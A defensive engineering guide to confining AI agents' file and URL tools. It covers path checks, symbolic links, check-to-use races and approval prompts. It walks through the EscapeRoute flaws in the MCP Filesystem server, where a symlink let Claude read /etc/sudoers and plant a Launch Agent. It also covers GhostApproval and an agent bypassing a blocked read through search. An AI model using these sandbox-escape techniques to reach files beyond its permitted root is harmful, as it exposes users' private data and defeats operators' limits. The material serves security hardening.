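  const rel = path.relative(ROOT, target);
  if (rel === ".." || rel.startsWith(".." + path.sep) || path.isAbsolute(rel)) {
    throw new Error("outside the allowed root");
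  }
  return target;
}
```

In Python, `wanted.anchor` is the part of the path that makes it absolute, such as a leading slash, and it is empty for a relative path. Node has no equivalent of `is_relative_to`, so the code computes the relative path from the root to the target and rejects the target if the first component of that path is `..`.

`open_in_root` should call `locate` itself so that no tool can skip the check. The result is accurate when `locate` runs, but a separate defence is needed in case somebody changes a link before `open_in_root` opens the file.

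### EscapeRoute

Many people run the MCP project's reference Filesystem server with Claude Desktop. The operator lists the allowed directories when starting the server. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes two flaws in its path check, which he found at the security company Cymulate in March 2025. They show how a server can resolve links, correctly determine whether the resulting path is inside the root, and then ignore the result.

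The simpler flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was that the server accepted any path whose text started with the path of an allowed directory. With `/private/tmp/allow_dir` as the allowed directory, the server also accepted `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a separate directory beside it. Names like this are common. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, which reports an independent discovery of the flaw, gives the example of a user who shares `/mnt/finance/data` with Claude and so also shares `/mnt/finance/data-archived`.

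CVE-2025-53109 concerned symbolic links. The server did resolve them, using code that amounted to this:

```js
// Simplified from the vulnerable version
try {
  const real = await fs.realpath(requested);
  if (!real.startsWith(root)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return real;
} catch {
  // Intended for files that do not exist yet
  const parent = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(requested));
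  if (!parent.startsWith(root)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return requested;
}
```

The `catch` block was there to handle files that a tool was about to create. `realpath` fails if the file does not exist, so the server checked the parent directory instead. But a JavaScript `catch` block catches every error thrown inside the `try`, including the server's own "Access denied" error.

In Beber's demonstration, a user with few privileges created the directory `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil`, and inside it a link called `test` that led to `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may run commands as administrator. Claude was running on behalf of a more privileged user. When it asked for `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil/test`, the following happened:

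1. The text of the path began with `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, so it passed the first comparison.
2. `realpath` followed the link and returned `/etc/sudoers`.
3. This was outside the allowed directory, so the server raised "Access denied".
4. The `catch` block took this error to mean that the file did not exist, and looked up the parent of the path as requested, which was `/private/tmp/allow_dir_evil`.
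5. The parent passed the faulty comparison, and the server returned the original path, link included.
6. The server read that path, and the operating system followed the link to `/etc/sudoers`.

Fixing the comparison alone would not have been enough. If the attacker could place the link in `allow_dir` itself, the link's parent would be inside the allowed directory, and step 5 would still succeed.

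The attacker could write through a symbolic link as well as read. Beber pointed one at the folder where macOS keeps Launch Agents, files that list programs to start when the user logs in. Claude wrote a file through the link, and the Mac opened Calculator at the next login. An attacker could have chosen a harmful program instead. At one point in the tests, Claude accessed a directory outside its allowed directories, then looked up which ones were allowed and commented that the access might be a security vulnerability.

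Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and the repaired version, 2025.7.1, came out on 1 July. Beber rates the severity of the prefix flaw at 7.3 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) rates it at 9.6. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the link flaw at 7.3 and also lists 0.6.4 as a repaired version. An attacker has to get a link or a suitably named directory onto the machine, which is easy on a shared computer and harder on a laptop with one user.

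### What the repair changed

Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110* reports that the repaired server uses a new function, `isPathWithinAllowedDirectories`, which adds the separator to the allowed directory before comparing paths. A path must now equal `/private/tmp/allow_dir` or start with `/private/tmp/allow_dir/`. Another project's code, hosted on the MCP server directory Glama, has a function of the same name that handles two special cases that are easy to forget. One is an allowed directory of `/`, where adding a separator gives `//`, which no normalised path starts with. The other is the root of a Windows drive, which needs similar treatment.

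That function normalises both paths as text without accessing the disk. If a developer copied it into another server without the call to `realpath`, it would still compare the paths correctly but would not protect against symbolic links.

The error handler now checks the parent directory only when the error code is `ENOENT`, the operating system's code for a missing file. It passes every other error back to the caller, so an "Access denied" error still results in a refusal.

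The release also changed how the server writes files, to protect against links created after the check. The server creates a new file in a mode that fails if the name is already taken, and it replaces an existing file by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old one. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, version 2026.7.10 still replaces files this way, which can discard the old file's metadata or break programs that still refer to it.

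### Telling "does not exist" from "not allowed"

The faulty handler is an easy mistake to repeat because languages with exceptions use them to report both missing files and refusals. It is safest to put only the call that resolves the path inside the `try`, do the comparison after the `try` block, and catch only the expected error, which in Python is `FileNotFoundError`. Catching the broader `OSError` would also catch `PermissionError`, which many developers would choose for a refusal. For this reason, `locate` raises its own `PathRefused`, which is not a subclass of `OSError`.

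Python's library for unpacking tar archives, `tarfile`, had a related flaw in 2025. A program can give it a filter that rejects dangerous entries, but when `errorlevel` was set to 0, which makes the library continue after errors, it extracted the rejected entries anyway (CVE-2025-4435, as GCVE lists it).

The tool should give the model the same message whether a path leads outside the allowed root or the file doesn't exist. Suppose `reports/latest` leads to Maria's private directory. If the tool reports "outside the allowed root" for `reports/latest/divorce.txt` and "no such file" for `reports/latest/lawsuit.txt`, it reveals which of the two files Maria has. A message such as "not found inside the working directory" avoids this and still lets the model correct a typing mistake. The tool can record the real reason in the log.

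### Files that do not exist yet

A file that `write_file` is about to create has no canonical path yet, but its parent directory does. With `new_file=True`, `locate` resolves the parent, appends the file name and checks the result. The name cannot take the path out of that directory, because the code has already rejected `..` and a file name cannot contain a slash.

Some libraries use the unresolved text when a path is missing. According to pkg.go.dev, the Go function `ValidatePathWithinBase` from GitHub resolves links in both paths, but for a path that does not exist yet it uses `filepath.Abs`, which does not resolve links. This fallback is fine for `drafts/new.md` in an ordinary directory. For `reports/latest/new.md`, however, the path appears to be inside the root, but the new file ends up in Maria's directory. Callers need to resolve the parent directory separately before creating anything.

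A link can also point to a file that does not exist. Suppose `drafts/new.md` is a link to `/home/maria/.profile`, and Maria has no such file. Resolving the path gives a "does not exist" error, and the parent directory, `drafts`, is inside the root. If the tool then opens the path in ordinary write mode, the operating system follows the link and creates a startup file in Maria's home directory. The tool should therefore create new files exclusively, with mode `"x"` in Python or the flag `"wx"` in Node, which fails if the name already exists, even as a link to a missing file. Glama's *write file* shows the reference server using the same flag.

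When several directories in a path do not exist yet, as may happen with `drafts/2026/october/new.md`, the tool should resolve and check the deepest directory that exists, then create the rest one at a time. A library call that creates all the directories at once will follow any symbolic link in the path, so the tool must not make that call on an unchecked path.

### Searches and listings

A tool that searches a directory must check every file it opens, including those the model never named. *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026) describes a server whose search lacked this check. Eve, a self-described automated security researcher, built the server and tried to read a file through a link that led outside the allowed directory. The server blocked the attempt. Eve then searched the whole directory for a word in that file, and the server returned the file's text. The search checked only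 its starting directory, then used a function that follows links to search everything below it.

Eve told the maintainer on 9 September 2026 and published the report a day later, before any reply, so it includes no confirmation from anyone else. But the explanation is plausible, and a simple fix is to call the check for every entry before opening or descending into it. According to the same report, the reference Filesystem server already does this.

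### A resolver that stopped early

The checks so far rely on the resolver returning a path with no links left in it. In June 2025 Python's maintainers disclosed a case where it did not. The `data` filter in `tarfile` is meant to keep an untrusted archive from writing outside the directory where a program unpacks it. The filter followed the right procedure by resolving each destination with `os.path.realpath` and comparing the result with that directory, but a crafted archive could still write elsewhere. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10. It affected programs that unpacked untrusted archives with the `data` or `tar` filter, and `data` became the default in Python 3.14 (GCVE, 2025).

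The check failed because of a limit on path length. `realpath` builds an absolute path one component at a time and calls the operating system to check whether each new component is a link. Linux accepts at most 4,096 bytes in a path, so if the links in an archive expand into a longer one, the call returns an error. In its default mode, `realpath` ignored the error and treated the component as an ordinary name, which left links beyond that point unresolved. `tarfile` compared this partly resolved path with the directory and accepted it. It then wrote to the original, much shorter path, and the kernel followed all of the links because it never needed the expanded path as a single string.

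This is similar to the EscapeRoute mistake. The default mode of `realpath` ignores errors so that callers can resolve paths to files that do not exist yet, but it also ignored an error unrelated to missing files. Python's fix added a mode, `strict=os.path.ALLOW_MISSING`, that allows missing files but reports every other error. `tarfile` now uses this mode.

`locate` avoids the problem by resolving with `strict=True`, which tolerates no errors. `safe_join` uses the default mode but returns the resolved path. Opening that path is safe from this mismatch because an overlong path fails to open, but a caller who checks with `safe_join` and then opens the original string is not protected.

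An agent that unpacks archives needs a Python version with this repair, whatever its own path checks do, because `tarfile` creates the files itself.

### Capital letters and accents

Windows and macOS normally ignore capitalisation in file names, so `Drafts/plan.md` and `drafts/plan.md` are the same file there, but different files on most Linux systems. macOS also ignores some differences in how Unicode represents a character, such as whether a program writes "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent.

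Case-insensitive file systems mostly cause false refusals in a containment check. A path that reaches the right directory under the spelling `/srv/agent/WORK` fails a case-sensitive comparison. Resolving the path does not always help, because Python on macOS follows links but keeps the capitalisation the caller typed. On Windows, Python's `is_relative_to` ignores case, and all2md, a document converter with an MCP server, compares case-normalised canonical paths. If a tool has to accept different spellings, it can use `os.path.samefile` to compare the root with each parent of the target by identity on disk instead of by name.

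A list of forbidden names can fail by allowing a path it should block, which is more dangerous than refusing a valid one. If `write_file` refuses `.git` using a case-sensitive check but the file system ignores case, a request for `.GIT/config` passes the check and changes `.git/config`. Git had this problem in 2014 (CVE-2014-9390). A malicious repository could overwrite a user's `.git/config` by spelling the directory with capitals, with an invisible Unicode character that Apple's file system ignored, or with a Windows short name. The comparison with forbidden names should therefore ignore case on every platform. For a tool that only writes drafts, it is safer to accept only names made of unaccented letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and single dots, with a letter or digit at the start.

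A tool should not normalise Unicode in a path after checking it. One common form of normalisation turns the single character "‥" into two full stops, and a full-width slash into an ordinary one, which can create a `..` that was not there during the check.

### Windows path forms

Windows accepts several kinds of path that have no equivalent on Linux.

| Form | Example | What Windows does with it | What the tool should do |
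|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-relative | `C:report.txt` | Starts from the current directory on drive C | Refuse drive letters |
| Root-relative | `\report.txt` | Starts from the top of the current drive | Refuse a leading slash or backslash |
| UNC | `\\server\share\report.txt` | Contacts another computer | Refuse before resolving |
| Short name | `GIT~1\config` | May open `.git\config` | Resolve, then compare names |
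| Alternate stream | `notes.md:extra` | Opens a second set of data stored in `notes.md` | Refuse colons |
| Trailing dot or space | `.env.` | Opens `.env` | Refuse |

A drive-relative path is easy to miss because Python does not count it as absolute. According to the Node.js documentation, listing `c:` and `c:\` can give different results because Windows keeps a current directory for each drive. The MCP kit rejects anything that starts with a letter and a colon. According to its comments, this also catches harmless identifiers such as `x:y`, and a setting can exempt parameters that hold them.

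The tool has to reject UNC paths, which name a folder on another computer, by checking their text before resolving them. Resolving a UNC path makes Windows connect to the server it names, and Windows may try to log in there with the user's account. An attacker who runs that server can collect the login exchange even if the tool then rejects the path.

Operators who keep the agent's files on a network share should configure the share as the root and still accept only relative paths from the model. They may need to test this setup first. *Fix UNC path validation*, an unmerged proposal by quocnam1 to change the reference Filesystem server, reports that the server turned `\\server\share` into `C:\server\share` while normalizing the path. The server then denied access to files in a share that the user had explicitly allowed. The proposal traces this to four places in the code, including one that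 runs at startup and corrupts the list of allowed directories. Such an error exposes no files, but a user who keeps getting refusals may respond by allowing a much larger directory.

Containment checks don't catch alternate streams or trailing dots, since the data really is inside the root. These forms can still bypass rules about names, because `.env::$DATA` and `.env.` both open `.env` but don't match a rule that refuses exactly `.env`. Python 3.13 added `os.path.isreserved`, which recognises colons, trailing dots and spaces, and device names such as `NUL` and `COM1`. On Windows, `locate` should call it on the path text from the model, along with the other refusals and before any disk access.

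## Symbolic links, and the gap between checking a file and opening it

`locate` accepts a path that passes through a symbolic link, provided the path leads to a file inside the allowed root. Some operators will want a stricter rule, and others a looser one. Any of these rules must still hold when the tool opens the file, which happens after `locate` has returned.

### Three policies for links

| Policy | What works | What it costs |
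|---|---|---|
| Refuse every link below the root | Plain files and directories | Breaks package managers' links, shared data directories and shortcuts such as `latest` |
| Follow links that stay inside the root | Links between parts of one project | Breaks links to shared directories and to programs installed elsewhere |
| Follow every link and rely on outer limits, such as a container | Everything | The model can reach any file that the tool's account can reach |

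Refusing every link is the easiest rule to implement correctly, because the tool never has to work out where a link leads. It would suit the documentation agent, which could name the month's directory instead of using `latest`. It works badly for software projects, where a coding agent that refuses links often can't read the source of a library the project depends on. pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, builds much of a project's `node_modules` directory out of symbolic links, and npm uses links to connect packages in the same repository. A Python virtual environment usually contains a link to the interpreter.

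The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* encourages developers to make refusing symbolic links optional unless it serves a specific security purpose, because links are very common and an operating system update can turn an ordinary directory in a path into a link.

A sensible default for file tools is to follow only links that stay inside the root. This keeps most projects working, but links to shared directories outside the root still fail. If every project on a team has a `data` link to `/mnt/team/data`, the operator can add that directory as a second, read-only root. The operator then decides which outside directories the agent can use, rather than anyone who can create a link.

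Following every link makes sense mainly for an agent that runs shell commands. Such an agent can print a file with `cat`, so a strict `read_file` would block only one of the ways it can read files. The operator has to treat everything that the container or account can reach as permitted.

On Windows, a tool that refuses symbolic links must also refuse junctions, which redirect one directory to another. Python's `is_symlink` returns `False` for a junction, so Python 3.12 added `is_junction`.

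### Hard links and mounts

A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, equivalent to the first. Unlike a symbolic link, it stores no path. If `/srv/agent/work/notes.md` and `/home/maria/diary.md` are hard links to one file, `realpath` returns `/srv/agent/work/notes.md` unchanged because the path contains no symbolic link to resolve, and the containment check accepts it.

Hard links are harder to misuse than symbolic links. They can't cross from one file system to another, and Linux doesn't let ordinary users make them to directories. Most Linux distributions also stop users from making a hard link to a file they don't own unless they can read and write it.

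A tool can check the file's link count, which is above one if the file has another name. The count doesn't show where the other name is, and many harmless files have more than one. For example, pnpm often hard-links package files from a central store, so a tool that refused every file with multiple links could lose access to much of `node_modules`. OpenClaw's file-access library for Node, fs-safe, has an option to refuse such files, but OpenClaw (2026) advises developers to treat it as an extra layer because it depends on what the platform reports. Putting the allowed root on its own file system is more reliable, because a hard link can't lead to a file on another file system.

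A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second location. Resolving links doesn't reveal it, because the mounted directory has an ordinary path below the root. Creating a bind mount normally requires administrator rights, so the operator is more likely than an attacker to have created an unsafe one. Linux can refuse to cross mounts while it resolves a path. This restriction applies only to mounts below the starting directory, so a tool can use it in a container whose working directory is itself a mount, but it blocks access to any shared directory mounted inside the project.

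### The name can change after the check

A canonical path is still a name, which the kernel looks up again when the tool opens the file. Suppose `locate` correctly returns `/srv/agent/work/reports/2026-10/summary.txt`. Before the tool opens the file, another process renames `2026-10` and puts a symbolic link to `/home/maria/private` in its place. The kernel follows the new link, and `read_file` returns a file from Maria's directory.

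Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, shows the same sequence in Go, where a program resolves all links, checks the result and then opens it. He also describes a race condition that doesn't require a symbolic link. If a path contains `..` and somebody moves a directory to a higher level while the kernel is resolving the path, the same number of upward steps can lead out of the root. Rejecting paths that contain `..` prevents this.

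The flaw in `@sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp` could be exploited through a symbolic link that had been in place for years, so it is not a check-to-use race, although SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026) calls it one. Such a race requires an attacker who can change a directory while the tool is running.

Attackers can alter the directories in a path more often than one might expect. Neil says few machines have several users now, but a container system can give untrusted code access to part of the disk. Agents also unpack archives and run build scripts, often in the directory that their file tools use. According to Snyk's *Safe Path Handling*, the security company's researchers exploited races in NixOS, a Linux distribution, to keep write access to files that should have been unchangeable. Neil considers it enough to validate the path beforehand if no attacker can alter the directories.

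### How often the race succeeds

Consider an idealised case. A process keeps switching a name between a plain file and a link to a private file, so that each is in place half the time. The tool looks the name up twice, once to check it and once to open it, and the two results are independent. The attack succeeds only if the check finds the plain file and the opening finds the link:

P(success) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

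The chance that 20 attempts all fail is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%. At least one of them therefore succeeds with probability about 99.7%.

The check finds the link in half of the attempts and refuses them. The log will record these refusals, but the attacker receives only two, on average, before the first success. Even if the AI application ended the session at the third refusal, the attacker would succeed before then about 70% of the time.

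The weak assumption is that the lookups are independent. They are independent only if the name has time to change repeatedly between them, and in a single function they may be only microseconds apart. Suppose each state lasts one millisecond and the lookups are ten microseconds apart. The name then switches from file to link between the lookups in only one attempt in 200, so the attacker needs about 140 attempts for an even chance of success.

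The estimate can also be too low. An attacker who can tell when the check has finished needs only one well-timed switch. Shortening the time between checking the file and opening it makes an attacker who is guessing less likely to succeed, but doesn't remove the gap.

### Opening from a directory handle

The tool can close this gap by checking and opening the file in a single operation. It opens the allowed root when it starts and keeps the directory handle. For each request, the kernel enforces the policy while resolving the path from that handle, so opening the file fails if a link has been changed. The tool then reads from the open file, which, as Snyk explains, still refers to the same object even if somebody renames it or puts another file in its place.

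The basic system call for this is `openat`, which opens a path relative to a directory handle. According to the rationale in POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, `openat` guarantees that the opened file is "located relative to the desired directory" (quoted by a contributor to Python's bug tracker, 2008). The file can still be outside that directory because, according to a Go proposal for safer file functions, plain `openat` permits absolute paths, relative paths that leave the directory and links that lead out of it.

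The flag `O_NOFOLLOW` makes the open call fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link, but the call still follows links earlier in the path. For example, opening `reports/latest/summary.txt` fails if `summary.txt` is a link, but not if only `latest` is. A program can check the whole path by opening one component at a time with this flag, using each directory's handle to open the next component, so that every component is the last one in its own call. Snyk recommends this method.

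Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which applies rules to every component in one call:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Fails if the path leaves the starting directory at any point |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the starting directory as `/`, so an absolute link leads to a place inside it |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses symbolic links in every component |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Refuses special links, mostly in `/proc`, that can lead straight to an object such as another process's open file |
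| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross a mount, including a bind mount |

With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, a tool follows only links that stay inside the root. To refuse every link, it should also set `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, which on its own still allows `..` and absolute paths. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently refuses magic links too, but that may change, so according to the manual, developers should set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly.

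`RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects every absolute symbolic link, even one that leads back inside the root. A link named `latest` works if it points to `2026-10` but fails if it points to `/srv/agent/work/reports/2026-10`. A path containing `..` can also fail with `EAGAIN` when the kernel cannot rule out a race. The program may retry, but should not fall back to an ordinary `open`.

The letter proposing `openat2` lists four earlier vulnerabilities that the flag now called `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` could have mitigated, including a race in Docker's command for copying files into and out of containers (CVE-2018-15664) (Sourceware, 2019). But the call is awkward to use. According to the manual, the standard C library has no function for it, and according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, no other system call supports `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`. So to delete or rename a file, a program has to open the parent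 directory safely first, then act on a single name relative to that handle. The developer of `openat2` also wrote libpathrs, a library that handles these details and emulates the call on older kernels. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent flag, `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`.

### Go and Rust

Go is the easiest of the common languages for this job. Since version 1.24, `os.OpenRoot` has returned an `os.Root`, which represents an open directory and has methods for opening, creating and deleting files below it. For a single file, `os.OpenInRoot(directory, name)` is enough. Both follow links that stay inside the root and refuse those that leave it. Neil suggests that code that joins a fixed directory to a file name from outside should probably use `os.Root` instead.

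`os.Root` does not block bind mounts. Neil explains that it protects against anything an ordinary user can create, including links, but not against constructs that need administrator rights. The `os.Root` documentation in the Go source code also lists a race condition on Unix in the methods that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps. If somebody replaces the file with a link during the operation, the change may apply to the link itself.

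In 2026 the Go developers fixed a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-39822. On Unix, `os.Root` used `O_NOFOLLOW` for each component, but a trailing slash makes the kernel follow the link anyway. A path such as `latest/` could therefore lead to a directory outside the root. According to Go's description of the fix, the flaw didn't give direct access to ordinary files, though an attacker could sometimes reach them by first moving the directory that contained them into the root. The new code first removes trailing slashes and never puts them back on a component. Its tests run the same operations with and without `os.Root` and compare the results. These tests are worth copying, along with the technique, when writing a similar function.

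The third-party Rust library `cap-std` gives programs a directory object and opens files only through that object, which is close to Hardy's idea of a capability.

### Python and Node

Python supports `openat` through the `dir_fd` parameter on Linux and macOS, but its standard library has no equivalent of `os.Root`. The following version of `open_in_root`, for reading, uses `locate` to follow legitimate links, then opens the resulting path without following any:

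```python
import os
import stat

ROOT_FD = os.open(ROOT, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY)

def open_parent(text: str, new_file: bool = False):
    parts = locate(text, new_file).relative_to(ROOT).parts
    if not parts:
        raise PathRefused("expected a file, not the root itself")
    folder = os.dup(ROOT_FD)
    try:
        for name in parts[:-1]:
            below = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW,
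                            dir_fd=folder)
            os.close(folder)
            folder = below
    except OSError:
        os.close(folder)
        raise
    return folder, parts[-1]

def open_in_root(text: str):
    folder, name = open_parent(text)
    try:
        fd = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW | os.O_NONBLOCK,
                     dir_fd=folder)
    finally:
        os.close(folder)
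    if not stat.S_ISREG(os.fstat(fd).st_mode):
        os.close(fd)
        raise PathRefused("not an ordinary file")
    return os.fdopen(fd, encoding="utf-8")
```

A canonical path contains no symbolic links, so the second stage normally succeeds. If somebody replaces a directory with a link after `locate` returns, `O_NOFOLLOW` makes `os.open` raise an error. The tool should report that error as a refusal and must not retry with the ordinary `open`. Unlike `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, this code accepts an absolute link that leads back inside the root. The final test rejects devices and named pipes, and `O_NONBLOCK` keeps the program from hanging if it opens a pipe.

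Node has no `openat`. Snyk says that it doesn't provide `O_NOFOLLOW` either, but OpenClaw's documentation says it does, and Node's `fs.constants` includes the flag on systems that support it. This protects only the last component, so Node needs another way to detect a changed directory. On Linux, a program can open the file and then find out from the kernel which file it has opened:

```js
import { open, readlink } from "node:fs/promises";
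import { constants as c } from "node:fs";

async function openInRoot(text) {
  const handle = await open(await locate(text),
                            c.O_RDONLY | c.O_NOFOLLOW | c.O_NONBLOCK);
  try {
    const actual = await readlink(`/proc/self/fd/${handle.fd}`);
    if (!isInside(ROOT, actual)) throw new Error("outside the allowed root");
    return handle;
  } catch (error) {
    await handle.close();
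    throw error;
  }
}
```

`isInside` contains the comparison from the end of `locate`. The program may briefly open an outside file, but it closes the file without reading anything. This is adequate when the program only reads files. When it writes, opening a file must not create or empty it, because the damage would be done before the check.

On macOS, which has no `/proc`, an alternative is fs-safe, which starts a Python helper process for operations that need a directory handle. If Python is missing, the library by default continues with weaker checks that don't fully protect against somebody swapping a parent directory. An operator who depends on the stronger protection should set the helper's mode to `require`, which makes the operation fail instead. On Windows the library always uses the weaker checks. OpenClaw created the project only in May 2026. Its documentation says that it is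 not a sandbox and recommends operating-system isolation against a hostile process.

CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, can help find this problem in existing JavaScript. Its query *Potential file system race condition* looks for code that checks a file by name and then uses the name again. The query's documentation recommends using file descriptors, the numbers that identify open files. The query has only medium precision, so a person has to review the results.

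### Writing a file safely

Closing a file won't undo any damage from a mistaken write. Since it was fixed after EscapeRoute, the reference Filesystem server has created new files in exclusive mode and replaced existing ones by renaming a new file over them. According to the comments in Glama's copy of `write_file`, both methods guard against symbolic links.

Exclusive creation checks that the name is unused and creates the file in one operation, so an attacker cannot insert a link in between. To change an existing file, the server writes the new version to a temporary file with 16 random bytes in its name, then renames it over the original. Renaming replaces the directory entry without following it, so if somebody has put a link there since the check, the link is removed and its target stays unchanged. The change is also atomic, so another program opening the file gets either the complete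 old version or the complete new one.

This method also limits the harm from hard links. If `notes.md` and Maria's `diary.md` are hard links to the same file, writing into that file changes the contents under both names, while renaming a new file over `notes.md` leaves `diary.md` unchanged. Somebody who created the hard link on purpose may not want this, but it is the safer result for an agent.

Neither method protects the directories earlier in the path. The server checks the full path and then passes it as text to Node, so if an attacker replaces `drafts` with a link after the check, the new file or the rename can end up outside the root. Python can avoid this by doing both steps from the directory handle that `open_parent` returns:

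```python
import secrets

def write_in_root(text: str, data: bytes):
    folder, name = open_parent(text, new_file=True)
    temp = f".{secrets.token_hex(16)}.tmp"
    try:
        fd = os.open(temp, os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_EXCL, 0o600,
                     dir_fd=folder)
        try:
            with os.fdopen(fd, "wb") as file:
                file.write(data)
            os.replace(temp, name, src_dir_fd=folder, dst_dir_fd=folder)
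        except BaseException:
            os.unlink(temp, dir_fd=folder)
            raise
    finally:
        os.close(folder)
```

This function replaces an existing file. The new file is readable only by its owner, so the tool has to copy the old file's permissions if other programs rely on them. A tool that should only create files can instead open the final name with `O_EXCL`, which has the same effect as Node's `wx` flag.

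### Why the next call needs its own check

A directory handle protects one operation, but an agent usually makes several calls to finish a task. It might get information about `drafts/guide.md`, read it, and later save a new version. Each call must check the path again, even if an earlier call approved the same string. OpenClaw warns that fs-safe functions that report on a file or list a directory cannot guarantee that a later operation will reach the same object.

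*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied this longer gap. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks for testing agents, and removed prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. They named the remaining 66 tasks TOCTOU-Bench. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and labelled 56 tasks as potentially vulnerable, because an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged.

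The study tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that checked for pairs of tools GPT-4o had labelled as risky detected only 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's own sequences and 14% in the sequences the agent planned. The third defence combined two risky calls into one tool, which shortened the average gap between check and use in the messaging tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences in place, the share of the agent's executed call sequences that were vulnerable fell from 12% to 8%.

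On 66 tasks, that is a fall from about eight to five. The paper doesn't explain how 12% fits with 55 vulnerable plans. The 12% may count only the cases the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. No attacker tried to exploit the gaps, and the tasks involved emails, calendars and simulated cloud files rather than symbolic links on a disk, so the study is weak evidence about how often real attacks would succeed. The measured delay is more useful, because an attacker can switch a link many times in 1.7 seconds. This makes the assumption of independent lookups far more realistic between calls than inside a single function.

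Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found only one other on these races, a study of agents that operate web browsers. In that setting, a page can change between the agent's decision to click and the click. Rashidi groups such races with permissions that outlast the task that needed them, because in both cases a system checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely.

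The path check belongs inside `read_file`, so it doesn't need a separate tool call. Reading and writing are harder to combine into one call, because the model needs the file's contents before it can generate the changes. Instead, `read_file` can return a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and `write_file` can require that hash and fail if the file has changed since it was read. This mainly prevents the tool from overwriting other people's edits, and `write_file` still needs its own path check.

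### What an approval prompt has to show

Many agents ask a person before they write a file. The person takes seconds or minutes to answer, and can judge only what is on the screen. If the model asks to change `drafts/new.md`, and that name is a link to a startup file in Maria's home directory, a tool that follows the link needs to show something like this:

```text
Write to:   /home/maria/.profile   (OUTSIDE THE PROJECT)
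Requested:  drafts/new.md
```

According to Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, six AI coding assistants could follow a symbolic link and change a file outside the project. In several cases, the user saw only the link's harmless name. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released fixes when Infosecurity Magazine published *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*.

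Anthropic rejected the report about Claude Code in February. It replied that the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the directory and then approved the edit. Wiz counters that approval requires accurate information, which a prompt showing only the link's name does not provide.

Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. A user who trusts a directory does not necessarily trust every file that a link inside it can reach, and the second confirmation does little to protect a user who can't see which file will change. Anthropic still has a point, because a malicious project can also contain build scripts that a user who trusts the project may run, and a correct prompt would not make that project safe to open.

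Anthropic told Wiz in a further statement on 7 July that Claude Code had warned about symbolic links since version 2.1.32. Anthropic said that it released this version on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report, and that the warning came from an internal review. However, Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected in its table, and writes in the text that versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn about sensitive files. Wiz published Anthropic's statement without explaining the difference.

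Wiz advises developers to resolve links before displaying a prompt, warn clearly when the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. An "undo" button is not enough, because another program may read the changed file before the user presses it. Rashidi describes a similar flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536), since repaired, that could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it.

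An accurate approval prompt can go out of date while the person reads it. The tool should open the parent directory before it asks, show that directory's real path with the file name, and keep the handle open until the person answers. It can then write through the same handle, replacing any link that has appeared under that name. A Node tool without such a handle should resolve the path again after approval and ask again if the target has changed. This catches a change made while the prompt was on screen, but leaves a short race before the write.

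## Parsing a URL and comparing its host with the allowlist

`fetch_url` has to extract the host from the string that the model wrote before it can compare that host with `docs.example.org`. It works only with text at this stage, because no DNS lookup has happened. The check is useful only if the HTTP client later extracts the same host from the same URL.

### The steps

1. Refuse backslashes, spaces, control characters and anything outside ASCII.
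2. Parse the string once, with the parser that the HTTP client uses.
3. Require `https`, or `http` if the tool really needs it.
4. Refuse user names and passwords.
5. Refuse every port except the scheme's standard one.
6. Compare the parsed host with the allowlist, either exactly or at a label boundary.
7. Give the parsed URL to the HTTP client and discard the original string.

In Node, the built-in `fetch` and the `URL` class share a parser, so the check is short:

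```js
const ALLOWED = new Set(["docs.example.org"]);

function checkUrl(text) {
  if (/[^\x21-\x7e]|\\/.test(text)) {
    throw new Error("expected plain ASCII without spaces or backslashes");
  }
  const url = new URL(text);
  if (url.protocol !== "https:") throw new Error("use https");
  if (url.username || url.password) throw new Error("remove the user name");
  if (url.port) throw new Error("use the standard port");
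  if (!ALLOWED.has(url.hostname)) throw new Error("host not on the allowlist");
  return url;
}
```

`fetch` turns the returned object back into text and parses it again. This is safe because the text is in the parser's own normalised form. Python's `httpx` client has a similar class, `httpx.URL`, and accepts `httpx.URL` objects in requests.

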